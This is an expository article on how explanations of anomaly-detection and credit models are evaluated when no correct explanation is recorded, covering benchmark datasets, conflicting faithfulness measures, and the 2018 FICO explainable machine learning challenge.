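# Judging explanations of anomalies when the correct explanation is unknown

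## What a correct explanation of an anomaly would be, and why it is seldom recorded

Anomaly detection is the search, usually by a computer program, for data that depart from what is normal for their source. Banks use it to catch fraudulent card payments, factories to find damaged products, and network operators to notice intruders and failing machines. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". In probabilistic terms, if p⁺(x) is the density of normal data at the point x, the anomalies are the points where that density is no higher than some small threshold τ:

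A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ}

A single illegal transaction is a point anomaly. Other data are anomalous only in context. For example, a mean daily temperature below freezing would be strange in the Amazon rainforest but ordinary in Antarctica. Items can also be anomalous as a group, even if each would seem normal on its own. Many researchers use "outlier" to mean "anomaly".

In most applications nobody knows p⁺, so a detector, the program that scores how anomalous data are, learns a stand-in for it from mostly normal data. Some detectors measure how far a point lies from its nearest neighbours, and others measure how sparse the data are around it. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, learns to rebuild normal data well, so a large rebuilding error suggests an anomaly. Each of these detectors outputs a score, but a fraud investigator with a queue of flagged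 payments can't tell from it where to start.

An explanation method supplies reasons for the flag. Database researchers, among them Jacob, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Exathlon*, call the task explanation discovery (ED). Suppose a clinic stores each patient's height, weight and body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A patient 1.75 m tall weighs 154 pounds, or about 70 kg, for an index of about 23. A clerk types 154 into a field meant for kilograms. The stored index becomes 154 / 1.75², about 50, and a detector flags the record. With invented numbers, the main forms of explanation would look like this:

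| Form | What the method returns |
|---|---|
| Feature scores | index 0.5, weight 0.4, height 0.1, age 0 |
| Feature subset (a subspace) | {height, weight} |
| Logical rule | weight above 140 kg and height below 1.80 m |
| Decision tree | split on index above 45, then on weight above 140 kg |
| Written text | "The recorded weight is far too high for a person of this height." |

A feature is one measured quantity, here a column of the clinic's table. Feature scores are the most widely used form of explanation for anomalies, according to *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* (Tritscher, Krause and Hotho, 2023). Two popular methods for producing them are LIME, which fits a simple model to the detector's behaviour near the flagged point, and SHAP, which divides the detector's output among the features by a rule from game theory. Some methods instead return a comparison, such as the nearest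 normal record or the smallest change that would make the flagged record normal (for example, changing the weight to 70 kg). Every explanation in the table is local, meaning that it covers one case, whereas a global explanation covers many cases or the whole detector.

### Three questions behind one flag

"The index is high", "the weight is wrong for the height" and "pounds were entered as kilograms" are all correct explanations of the clinic's record, but they answer different questions.

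"The index is high" is about the detector. If the detector only compares each patient's index with everyone else's, the high index is the whole reason for the score. Agreement between an explanation and the detector's actual behaviour is called fidelity. A researcher can test for it without knowing anything about the patient, by lowering the index, running the detector again and seeing whether the score drops. But a faithful explanation is little help if the detector is bad. Tritscher and colleagues describe detectors that performed well on photographs of factory defects while relying on spurious correlations in the images. A faithful explanation of such a detector would highlight the spurious pattern and could miss the defect.

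"The weight is wrong for the height" is about the data. A statistician could reach it without a detector, by plotting weight against height and noticing a point far from the rest. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) treats this as a separate case, because sometimes an expert supplies the anomaly and there is no model to explain.

"Pounds were entered as kilograms" is a claim about what happened in the world, and the record does not contain that information. A man of 1.75 m who really weighs 154 kg would produce exactly the same row, with the same score and the same departure from normal, but the explanation would be false for him. To establish it, somebody has to weigh the patient again or find the original form. Of the three explanations, only this one would lead the clinic to correct a field and leave the patient alone.

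The survey by Li and colleagues draws a related distinction between three definitions of an anomaly, using card fraud as an example. The bank wants to find people who obtain goods or money by unethical means (the Oracle-Definition). Its detector may catch only unprecedentedly high payments and payments in new places (the Detection-Definition). The explanation method may then apply its own criterion and report that the payment happened at midnight (the Explanation-Definition). No two of these definitions are guaranteed to coincide.

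A ground-truth explanation is a trusted record of why an item is anomalous, and correctness is agreement with that record. But the record may give the cause of the anomaly, while the explanation being scored gives the detector's reason for flagging it. If the cause recorded in the clinic's file is "unit error", then "the index is high" scores zero, though it may describe the detector perfectly. In its catalogue of evaluation measures, DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, notes that human-annotated answers test whether an explanation is plausible to people, since the annotations reflect human expectations and not the model's own decision logic.

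An explanation can also score low on correctness because of a fault in the detector. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, consider a detector that flags a true anomaly for reasons irrelevant to what makes it one. An explanation that follows this detector will put the important features late in its list, and the explanation method cannot correct this. For this reason, Tritscher and colleagues used only strong detectors when they compared explanation methods. On a fraud dataset, they chose the detector with the second-best results because the best one made erratic decisions.

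### Why nobody wrote the reasons down

Correct explanations are seldom recorded partly because anomalies are rare. A widely used dataset of card payments, listed in *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026), contains 492 frauds among 284,807 payments, or 0.17%. A network-traffic dataset in *CausalTAD* (2026) has 30 anomalies in 95,156 records. Collecting many explained cases would mean sifting an enormous amount of normal data. Anomalies also vary a great deal, and detectors are used partly to find new kinds, for which there are no past diagnoses to copy.

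Sometimes nobody knows the explanation yet. Ruff and colleagues observe that most datasets have no labels, so it remains unclear "which data points are anomalies and why". Some anomalies are measurement errors, like the clinic's. Others are discoveries that no theory explains yet, and their examples include a cancer patient who survives much longer than expected. An oncologist can confirm that such a patient is unusual and still have no idea of the cause. In computer security, an explanation may exist but take an investigation to find. Siddiqui and colleagues mention an employee who, for an innocent reason, copies and prints far more than coworkers do.

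An expert can sometimes find the reason for an anomaly, but the work is expensive. A nurse can see at a glance that a body mass index of 50 is unusual, but finding out that somebody typed the weight in pounds takes a telephone call or a second weighing. Tracing the cause of a failed server or a suspicious invoice costs more. *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth* (2024) gives only two ways to obtain ground truth: computing it and costly expert labelling. The expense also distorts the evaluation of detectors. According to *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026), an older thesis that appeared online that year, the best test of a method on medical data is the judgment of human experts, but most researchers resort to surrogate measures because experts cost too much.

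Money and patience would not remove the next obstacle, which is that one anomaly may have several correct explanations of the same kind. Panjei, Gruenwald and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on outlier explanations*, give a neat example. They set out two definitions, both in use, of the features responsible for an anomaly o. Under one definition the answer is the smallest subspace S in which the anomaly score of o, looking only at the features in S, exceeds a threshold τ:

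f(π_S(o)) > τ, and no smaller subspace also exceeds τ

Here f is the scoring function and π_S(o) is the point o with all features outside S removed. Under the other definition, a function h assigns each feature a contribution score, and the answer is a subset in which every feature scores above a threshold γ. The paper's example is a point with three features, x, y and z. It stands apart from the normal data equally when plotted on x and z or on y and z, so {x, z} and {y, z} both satisfy the first definition. If the contributions are 0.1 for x, 0.1 for y and 0.8 for z, and γ is 0.2, the second definition yields {z}, so the same point has three correct answers.

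The clinic's record has the same problem. Its index is calculated from height and weight, so either {index} or {height, weight} isolates the record. Correlated features generally cause this problem because they carry much of the same information, and they are common in real tables. A method that returned {index} would lose marks on a benchmark that stored only {height, weight}, even though the compiler's choice between the two was a matter of taste.

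*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) covers only feature scores for models of tabular data, and reports that even in this narrow setting different methods often give contradictory explanations. Without a trusted record or a list of all the acceptable answers, nobody can tell whether two conflicting explanations are both valid or one of them is wrong. Researchers have not even settled what counts as an explanation. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) lists a formal definition, which it calls the field's "holy grail", among the open problems.

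Finally, some explanations exist but are kept private. A company that has investigated its own outages may hold the records that researchers lack. Jacob and colleagues note that recent industrial systems for tracing the causes of database anomalies rely largely on proprietary code and data.

### What the standard datasets contain

A typical dataset for testing anomaly detectors is a table of features with an extra column of ground-truth labels that mark each row as normal or anomalous. The labels are enough to count a detector's hits and false alarms, but the dataset doesn't record why any row is anomalous.

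The way people assemble such tables makes the gap easy to understand. *MacrOData* (2026) builds a large new benchmark by searching hundreds of millions of real tables for those in which one value of one column, such as "fraud", "failure" or "defect", identifies the anomalous rows. That value, originally recorded for some other purpose, becomes the label. *MacrOData* then drops the other categorical columns, which would presumably include any column for the type of failure.

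*CausalTAD* lists the older datasets that researchers use most, and at least twenty of them lack even column names. An expert could not add explanations to those tables today, because someone who sees only columns 3 and 4 cannot tell that a weight is wrong for a height.

When no correct explanation has been recorded, some researchers compute one to use in its place. *Tab-Shapley* (2025) uses twelve real datasets with ground truth for individual features, but the feature labels come from COPOD, itself a detection method. A high score against them therefore shows agreement with COPOD, and not necessarily with the truth. Panjei and colleagues raise the same worry about a similar procedure, in which a researcher runs a detector on every possible subset of the features and takes the most anomalous subset as the right answer. The result can be no better than the detector. The procedure is also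 slow, since 10 features have 1,023 non-empty subsets and 15 have 32,767.

A few datasets record reasons that people supplied. Tritscher and colleagues found two that suited their comparison. MVTec contains photographs of industrial products and materials in which annotators marked the pixels in each defect. The other contains accounting records from a simulated company in which participants committed fraud, and auditing experts identified the entries that reveal each fraud. Both datasets record how the data depart from normal; an MVTec mask, for example, shows where a scratch is but not how it got there.

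*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine earlier benchmarks for time series (measurements taken repeatedly over time) with a new one, SHAD. None of the nine labels the individual measurements that an anomaly affects, and only Exathlon includes any evaluation of explanations. SHAD has 215 series of 171 measurements each, from a storage cluster in which engineers deliberately disconnected disks, cut servers off from the network and killed processes. It includes written descriptions of every failure and labels for each measurement.

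The SHAD labels mark only the measurements that belong to the component the engineers attacked, but Stanzione and colleagues report that a server failure disturbs measurements across the whole system. An explanation method that listed the disturbed measurements on the other servers would be right about the data and would still lose marks. Labelling only the cause makes sense for an engineer who has to repair the cluster, but it means that a SHAD score measures how well a method finds causes. A method built to describe departures from normal may look worse on SHAD than it is.

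### The same complaint, 2015 to 2026

Siddiqui and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it was unclear how to evaluate explanations quantitatively, because the benchmarks "do not come with either ground truth explanations or analysts". They built a simulated analyst to get around this. In 2020, Jacob and colleagues wrote that explanation discovery methods remained hard to compare because the field lacked ground-truth explanations and automated ways to evaluate them. They produced their own data by causing faults in a computing cluster. Panjei and colleagues found that the ground truth was often missing from real datasets or closed to the public. In 2023, after reviewing more than 150 articles, Li and colleagues concluded that the question of how to evaluate these techniques "remains unanswered". *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth* reported in 2024 that few studies had evaluated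 explanations of anomalies at all, and only a few of those had measured correctness.

Recent papers all suggest that correct explanations are still seldom recorded, though most concern explanations of machine-learning models in general and so bear on anomalies only indirectly. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) still lists the shortage of datasets with annotated explanations among the field's difficulties. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which proposes a new way to compute feature scores for tables, tests correctness only on synthetic data because the true scores are unavailable for real data. SHAD, from October 2026, is direct evidence about anomalies, and the researchers who built it had to cause every failure themselves.

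Researchers who create their own anomalies can now know the right answer, at least to the question they chose to record. The 2015 complaint still applies almost unchanged to anomalies that arise on their own. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) attributes the large number of competing measures mostly to the lack of any external reference. Without one, researchers use internal criteria, which are properties of the explanation that they can compute without knowing the right answer, and they have not agreed on which ones to use.

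## Seven explanation methods, each scored by different measures

Jacob and colleagues needed automated ways to score explanations for their Exathlon benchmark, so they surveyed how earlier researchers had judged the explanations produced by seven methods. Two of the methods, EXstream and MacroBase, come from database research and explain anomalies in streams of measurements. The other five explain machine-learning models.

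| Method | What it returns | How its authors judged it |
|---|---|---|
| EXstream | conditions that separate an abnormal period from normal ones | length; agreement with known features; prediction accuracy |
| MacroBase | a combination of conditions typical of the anomalies | running time |
| LIME | the weights of a simple linear model fitted near one case | share of the known important features it found; overlap with features known to be noise |
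| Anchors | an if-then rule for one case | coverage (how many cases the rule applies to); precision (how often it is right about them) |
| Interpretable decision sets | a set of if-then rules for many cases | prediction accuracy; number and length of rules; three fractions specific to rule sets |
| SHAP | a score for each feature in one case | inspection by eye, on images of handwritten digits |
| Tree regularization | a decision tree that imitates a neural network | prediction accuracy |

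No measure appears in all seven rows. Prediction accuracy, the most common, appears in three. Length and running time are proxy measures, which researchers can compute without a ground-truth explanation, but neither measures whether an explanation is correct. Inspection by eye is more common than its single row suggests. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* cites a review of about 300 papers proposing explanation methods, a third of which offered only anecdotal evidence.

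### Why a measure for one method may not fit another

The survey lists 13 measures, and Jacob and colleagues judged that six of them would not carry over to their benchmark. Prediction accuracy, for example, has no direct meaning for SHAP or LIME, which produce feature scores. In the previous section's example of a clinic record with a weight of 154 kg, a researcher can apply the rule "weight above 140 kg and height below 1.80 m" to every patient in the table and count how many typing errors it catches. The feature scores "index 0.5, weight 0.4, height 0.1" can't be applied to another patient in this way, because they include no cutoff for when an index is too high.

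Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, add a step to get around this. They compute feature scores for many cases, sort each feature's values into 20 bins and average the scores within each bin, which gives a curve for each feature. To predict the model's output for a new case, they read the score for each feature value off its curve and add up the scores. In the clinic, this would mean explaining the model's output for hundreds of patients to learn what score a weight of 90 kg usually gets.

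The extra step is not part of SHAP or LIME, and it affects the result. When Selbæk and Hammer used the curves as they were, LIME's predictions accounted for 54% of the variation in the model's output and SHAP's for 80%. When they rescaled each curve to fit as well as possible, these figures rose to 76% and 82%. They also warn against the shortcut of predicting a new case from the SHAP totals of nearby cases. The SHAP scores for a case always add up to the model's output minus its average output, so someone could invent the individual scores, keep the totals, and get exactly the same predictions.

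Rules have a different weakness. Jacob and colleagues point out that "the CPU usage is too high" may mean above 50% in one setting and above 80% in another. A rule with an 80% threshold can therefore explain one anomaly well but score badly on the next. Feature scores avoid this problem because they don't include thresholds.

Other measures depend on conditions that only some methods meet. Coverage makes sense for a rule, but a SHAP explanation is designed to cover only one case. LIME's measures require a model whose important features the researcher already knows, but MacroBase can explain data without a model. EXstream's agreement measure requires a ground-truth explanation. EXstream calls this measure "consistency", but Exathlon uses that word for whether an explanation stays the same across similar data, so even scores with the same name may not be comparable.

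### Three new methods and a new way to score them

In *Explainability for Misinformation in Financial Statements*, Vaishampayan, Shinde and colleagues (2022) proposed three methods intended to tell auditors which figures made a company look suspicious, along with a way to evaluate those methods. They used 18 figures, such as total assets and inventories, from the accounts of 4,091 companies listed on the Indian stock market.

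The first method, EMD, ranks companies by distance from the average company, then removes up to three figures at a time and checks how far the suspicious company falls in the ranking. EiForest splits the data at random many times and looks for the figures that help isolate the company. EMI searches for two or three conditions that the company shares with as few others as possible. For Ashapura Mine, the conditions it found were shareholders' funds of −1.44 billion rupees or less and a pre-tax profit of at least 1.41 billion.

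Vaishampayan and colleagues compared these methods with SHAP and LIME on ten companies. Auditors had criticised the accounts of all ten, so the team could use the figures the auditors mentioned as something close to ground truth. EMI had the best average precision, which is the share of a method's figures that the auditors also mentioned. It averaged 0.38, compared with 0.22 for LIME and 0.20 for SHAP. But the team kept five figures each from SHAP and LIME and only two or three from EMI, which raised EMI's precision. For example, the auditors of CFL Capital mentioned only total liabilities. SHAP, LIME and EMI all found it, but SHAP and LIME had a precision of 0.20 and EMI had 0.50. LIME had the best recall, which is the share of the auditors' figures that a method found.

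The team's second evaluation needs no auditors. It replaces every figure named in an explanation with that figure's median and measures how far the company's anomaly score falls:

Δ = A(x) − A(x′)

Here A is a detector (the team used an autoencoder), x is the company's record and x′ is the altered record. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, Δ is 0.2. Test A compares this drop with drops from altering the same figures in 30 other companies' records. Test B compares it with drops from altering 30 random sets of other figures in the same record. An explanation passes if Δ is significantly larger than the average of the 30 comparison drops.

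| Method | F1 against the auditors (combines precision and recall) | Passed test A, of 10 | Passed test B, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMI | 0.37 | 4 | 5 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 4 | 6 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 2 | 5 |
| EMD | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| EiForest | 0.18 | 3 | 4 |

EMI agrees best with the auditors, but LIME narrowly leads on the new tests. EiForest agrees least with the auditors but beats SHAP on test A. The conflict is clearer in individual companies. EMI's explanation for Ashapura Mine named exactly the two figures the auditors had mentioned, but it failed test A. Its explanation for Oudh Sugar Mill passed both tests, although it named two figures the auditors had not mentioned.

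The new tests measure how much the named figures influence an autoencoder, which is closer to fidelity than to correctness. They are unfair to SHAP and LIME even as tests of fidelity, because the team had used those methods to explain a different model, a random forest trained on 282 companies. Passing is also easier than "statistically significant" suggests, because with 30 comparison drops, a drop only about a third of a standard deviation above their average is enough.

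### Different explanations of the same prediction

The choice of measure matters more because the methods often return different explanations. For Winsome Diamond, one of the ten companies, the three new methods selected ten figures in total, with no overlap. SHAP and LIME selected the same five figures, but in different orders.

Explanations of ordinary predictions conflict too. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* shows four explanations of a neural network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. SHAP counts the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input, counts it as evidence for diabetes.

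Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, gave this problem its name. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said that they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most of them looked at the top five to ten features and cared about which features were there, their order, and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down. The team turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

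feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

They then compared six methods on four datasets of tables, text and images. On a criminal-justice dataset with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but with k set to 5, any two lists must share at least three features, and two random lists would score 0.71 on average. On news articles, which have many more features, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to less than a tenth of the top features. On images, agreement depended on the methods and on the size of the regions they scored. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored blocks of pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

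Some of these conflicts may be between explanations that are both valid, like {index} and {height, weight} for the clinic's record.

### Measures that disagree about the same explanations

Even measures of the same property can rank explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for three common measures of fidelity, which many researchers call faithfulness. Its example is a model with four features, each on or off, that outputs 20 when all four are on. Switching off feature 1 alone lowers the output by 12, and switching off feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively.

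In this example, infidelity is the average squared difference between a feature's score and the actual drop in output from turning that feature off. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the two top-scored features stay on. Lower is better for both. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output from turning those two features off, and higher is better.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
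|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The scores 12, 3, 2, 1 correctly predict the effect of switching off any single feature, but features 1 and 2 on their own produce an output of only 1. Switching off either feature 3 or feature 4 has little effect, but switching off both lowers the output by 19. The measures conflict because the features interact, so calculating them more carefully would not remove the conflict. A list of scores can describe the effects of changing one feature, the features that are sufficient for the output, or the features that are necessary for it, and readers can't tell which from the list alone.

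Shanklin and colleagues built their example to produce a conflict, so it can't show how often conflicts occur in practice. Selbæk and Hammer provide evidence on that from 1,040 comparisons, covering 13 real datasets, four kinds of model and 20 random splits of each dataset. In each comparison, they ranked SHAP, LIME and two methods that draw a curve for each feature, first by how well the explanations predicted the model's output and then by each of five established measures. They compared the first ranking with each of the others using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. The result was 0.45 for faithfulness correlation and 0.43 for infidelity, which are both fidelity measures. It was 0.04 for a measure of stability, and about 0.00 and 0.01 for two measures of simplicity.

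A simple explanation need not be faithful, so the low figures could just reflect different properties. But Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations on purpose, and both simplicity measures scored the damaged versions better than the originals. The infidelity measure did not detect explanations whose values they had shuffled.

Other studies find more agreement between measures. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, applied 17 measures to 13 explanation methods for models that read documents. Several fidelity and simplicity measures agreed moderately or strongly, and a method that hides parts of the input and records how the output changes ranked as the most faithful overall. They judged two measures unreliable, including a version of infidelity. Closer to anomaly detection, *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*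 (2025) found that DeepLIFT outperformed the other methods on four of five measures, while the ranking of SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients changed with the measure. A clearly better method can apparently stay first when the measure changes, but the order of the others is much less stable.

### Choosing a method and choosing a measure

An engineer who gets two conflicting explanations of an alert has little basis for choosing between them. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Published scores may not predict which explanations users will find helpful. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared seven automated measures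 with people's ratings of counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the result. The correlations were generally weak and varied widely across the three datasets.

An author, by contrast, can choose from many measures. *ProfileXAI* (2025) recommends LIME for the best balance of qualities, Anchors for brevity and SHAP for capturing interactions between features, so a paper about any of the three could report a measure on which that method does best. The choice need not be dishonest, since someone who develops a rule-based method will naturally think of counting rules.

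A measure can also favour a method because both use the same calculation. LIME's linear model is meant to fit a model's outputs for slightly altered inputs. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* proves that if a measure scores explanations by how well they fit such outputs, some method of LIME's kind will be optimal on it by construction. The paper then tests two common measures that alter inputs in this way, using lending and criminal-justice models that decide by sex or race but are built to hide this from LIME or SHAP. In half of the 20 tests, explanations that revealed the sex or race feature did not score higher than those that concealed it. The paper's own measure passed all ten of its tests, though the same researchers designed the comparison.

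*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that authors publish each measure with a standard form that lists its assumptions and known failures. One field, "gaming risk", is for ways a method could raise its score without giving better explanations. For precision against the Indian auditors' comments, the entry could be that a method can raise its score by naming fewer figures.

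## The FICO challenge: explanations judged by data scientists

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main consumer credit score in the United States, ran a contest called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. The organisers chose the measure and applied it to every entry, whereas researchers who test their own explanation methods can choose the measure themselves. The call for entries, reprinted by Data Science Central, lists Google and academics at Berkeley, Oxford, Imperial, UC Irvine and MIT as partners. FICO gave the explanations to data scientists, who had to use them to work out what each model would predict. It did not compute a score from the explanations themselves.

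### About 10,000 loans and no recorded reasons

FICO supplied about 10,000 anonymised applications for a home equity line of credit, which lets homeowners borrow against their house as they need money. The applicants asked for between $5,000 and $150,000, according to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*. The 23 features describe each applicant's credit history, including the number of accounts in good standing, the months since the last missed payment, and credit-card and similar debt as a percentage of the credit limit. Another feature, the external risk estimate, resembles a credit score and correlated very strongly with repayment in early tests for *ViCE* (2020), a tool for exploring a model's predictions.

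The data also include the outcome of each loan. The outcome is "bad" if the borrower was at least 90 days late with a payment at some point in the 24 months after the account opened, and "good" otherwise. A cleaned copy, OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023), has 9,871 rows and 24 columns, one for each of the 23 features and one for the outcome. No column records why a borrower fell behind. For example, a borrower may have lost a job a year after getting the loan, which the application could not show.

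Even the recorded values can be hard to interpret. Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, had to infer the meaning of the code −7 from repayment rates. In the column for months since the last missed payment, they concluded that it most likely meant no missed payment in seven years. In the column for months since the last credit inquiry, it meant an inquiry within the past week. The same code was a good sign in one column and a bad sign in the other. OpenML's copy of the data replaces all these codes with blanks, which erases the difference.

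Predicting repayment is not anomaly detection. In OpenML's copy of the dataset, 5,136 borrowers had one outcome and 4,735 had the other, so a bad outcome was not unusual. The entrants could also train their models on thousands of labelled examples of each outcome, whereas an anomaly detector usually learns from mostly normal data.

Jacob and colleagues nevertheless cite the challenge in their Exathlon paper, because FICO designed it to evaluate the kind of explanation method they wanted to compare on anomalies. Every case in FICO's data also had a trusted label but no trusted reason for that label, which is the gap they complain about. They object that FICO relied on people to evaluate the explanations.

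### How the judges scored an entry

According to the call for entries, data scientists at FICO would evaluate the explanations "qualitatively", and teams were asked to "tell the story of their model". But a numerical evaluation decided the winner. When it announced the results, FICO described two criteria: how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but had not seen the model's prediction, and how long that person took to go through them.

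The fullest account comes from the winning team's colleagues at IBM. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022), in *AI Explainability 360*, describe the procedure from a presentation that FICO gave. The judges received local and global explanations without the model's predictions, and then had to guess the model's output. The accuracy of their guesses counted for 70% of the score and the time they took for 30%:

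score = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × time score

Arya and colleagues do not give the formula that turned minutes into a time score. Suppose that it runs from 0 for the slowest to 1 for the fastest. With invented numbers, two explanations might compare like this:

| Explanation | Accuracy of guesses | Time score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.56 + 0.27 = 0.83 |

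Explanation B wins because it is quicker to use, although it leads to twice as many wrong guesses.

Speed could matter more than its 30% weight suggests. If a model predicts "good" and "bad" equally often, a judge who tosses a coin will be right half the time. Accuracy then ranges in practice from 0.5 to 1, a difference worth 0.35 points, while time is worth up to 0.30. On this invented scale, a blank explanation would score 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 if the judge tossed a coin instantly. An explanation that raised accuracy to 0.80 but lowered the time score to 0.20 would get only 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

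It is also not completely clear what the judges had to predict. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) quotes the task as testing how well data scientists could use the explanation and "their best judgements" to make predictions for selected cases. This could mean predicting the model's output, as in IBM's account, or whether the borrower repaid. A judge who followed IBM's winning rules exactly would predict the model's output correctly every time, but would predict repayment correctly for only 72% of borrowers.

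Russell objected that the task did not require good explanations, since an uninterpretable algorithm that made accurate predictions could potentially solve it. The judges did not see the predictions and had to rely on the explanations and their own knowledge, which partly answers this objection.

### The three winning entries

| Team | Entry | Accuracy at predicting repayment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
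| IBM Research | two rules with three conditions each | 72% | first place |
| New York University | a visual tool | not given in the university's announcement | second place |
| Duke University and partners | an additive model with an interactive display | 73.8% | FICO Recognition Award |

Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *TED*, print IBM's rules in full. The model predicts a good outcome if the applicant satisfies either of these:

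- at least 23 accounts in good standing, an external risk estimate of at least 70, and debt of no more than 63% of the credit limit
- at most 22 accounts in good standing, an external risk estimate of at least 76, and debt of no more than 78% of the credit limit

An invented applicant with 30 accounts in good standing, a risk estimate of 74 and debt at 40% of the limit satisfies the first rule, so the model predicts "good". With a risk estimate of 68, the prediction would be "bad". A judge can work this out with three comparisons, and a careful judge can always predict correctly because the explanation is the whole model.

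The algorithm that produced the rules was well suited to this kind of judging. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, designed it to keep errors low within a limit on complexity, measured as the number of rules plus the total number of conditions in them. IBM's two rules had a complexity of eight. The judges' formula also rewarded accuracy and brevity, but it measured how accurately people could guess the model's output, not how accurately the model predicted repayment.

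The Duke entry, described by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, has more parts. It divides the 23 features into 10 groups of one to four. Each value of a feature adds or subtracts points. For example, an external risk estimate of 63 or lower adds 1.799 points of risk, one of 71 to 75 adds 0.269, and one of 81 or higher subtracts 1.094. The model turns the points in each group into a probability of default and combines the ten probabilities into a final one. FICO had asked that certain features push the risk in only one direction so that, for instance, a more recent missed payment never improves an applicant's prospects. The team did this by restricting the signs of the points.

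An interactive display shows the whole calculation. It also gives shorter explanations of a single prediction, including the factors that contributed most, similar past applicants, and a rule that holds for many people. One such rule is that the model predicts high risk for all 700 people who have an external risk estimate below 63 and debt above 73% of their credit limit.

We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* summarises an article about a team that "did not follow the rules" because it submitted a fully interpretable model. According to this summary, the goal was to build a complicated black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, and then explain it. But the call for entries was for models "with both high accuracy and explainability", which does not require a black box. The team, Chen and colleagues, says only that the guidelines did not necessarily call for a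 model that people could understand as a whole. IBM's winning entry, a set of rules, was not a black box either.

Neither team gave up much accuracy. In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin, who worked on the Duke model, lists its accuracy as 73.8%, compared with 73% for the best black box and 71.8% for IBM's rules. IBM's rules would misjudge about 20 more applicants in every 1,000 than Duke's model. The rules only sort applicants into good and bad, while Duke's model gives a probability that a lender could use to rank them.

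Rudin also compares how well the models rank borrowers, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen bad borrower than to a randomly chosen good one. She reports 0.806 for Duke and 0.62 for IBM. The IBM figure is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 71.8%, because the two numbers should nearly match for yes-or-no predictions on data split evenly between good and bad borrowers.

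Two undergraduates, Oscar Gomez and Steffen Holter, won second place with the computer scientist Enrico Bertini. They competed mainly against professional groups, industry-affiliated laboratories and doctoral candidates, according to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*. The NYU group later used the same loans to demonstrate *ViCE*, which shows changes to an applicant's features that would reverse a prediction.

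### What a correct guess shows

The FICO judging measured whether a person could predict a model's output from an explanation. This is related to fidelity, but a correct guess does not prove that the explanation describes how the model produced its output. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for 700 people describes a pattern in the predictions, not the model's calculations. A judge who used the rule would guess correctly for all 700 even if the model had used neither feature in the rule, only others that correlate with them.

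The judging did not test whether explanations were correct, since nobody knew why any borrower had fallen behind. Suppose a borrower missed payments after a divorce. The model predicts "bad" because of high card debt, the explanation cites that debt, and the judge guesses "bad". The explanation gets full marks, although the debt may have had nothing to do with the missed payments.

Each team also brought its own model, so the scores mixed the quality of the explanation with the simplicity of the model. To compare two explanation methods fairly, the organisers would have needed to apply both to the same model. A model that predicted "good" for everyone, for example, would need only a one-line explanation. Judges would guess its output perfectly and almost instantly, but no lender could use it. The formula that Arya and colleagues report has no term for the model's own accuracy, but FICO asked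 for accurate models, so it may have checked accuracy separately.

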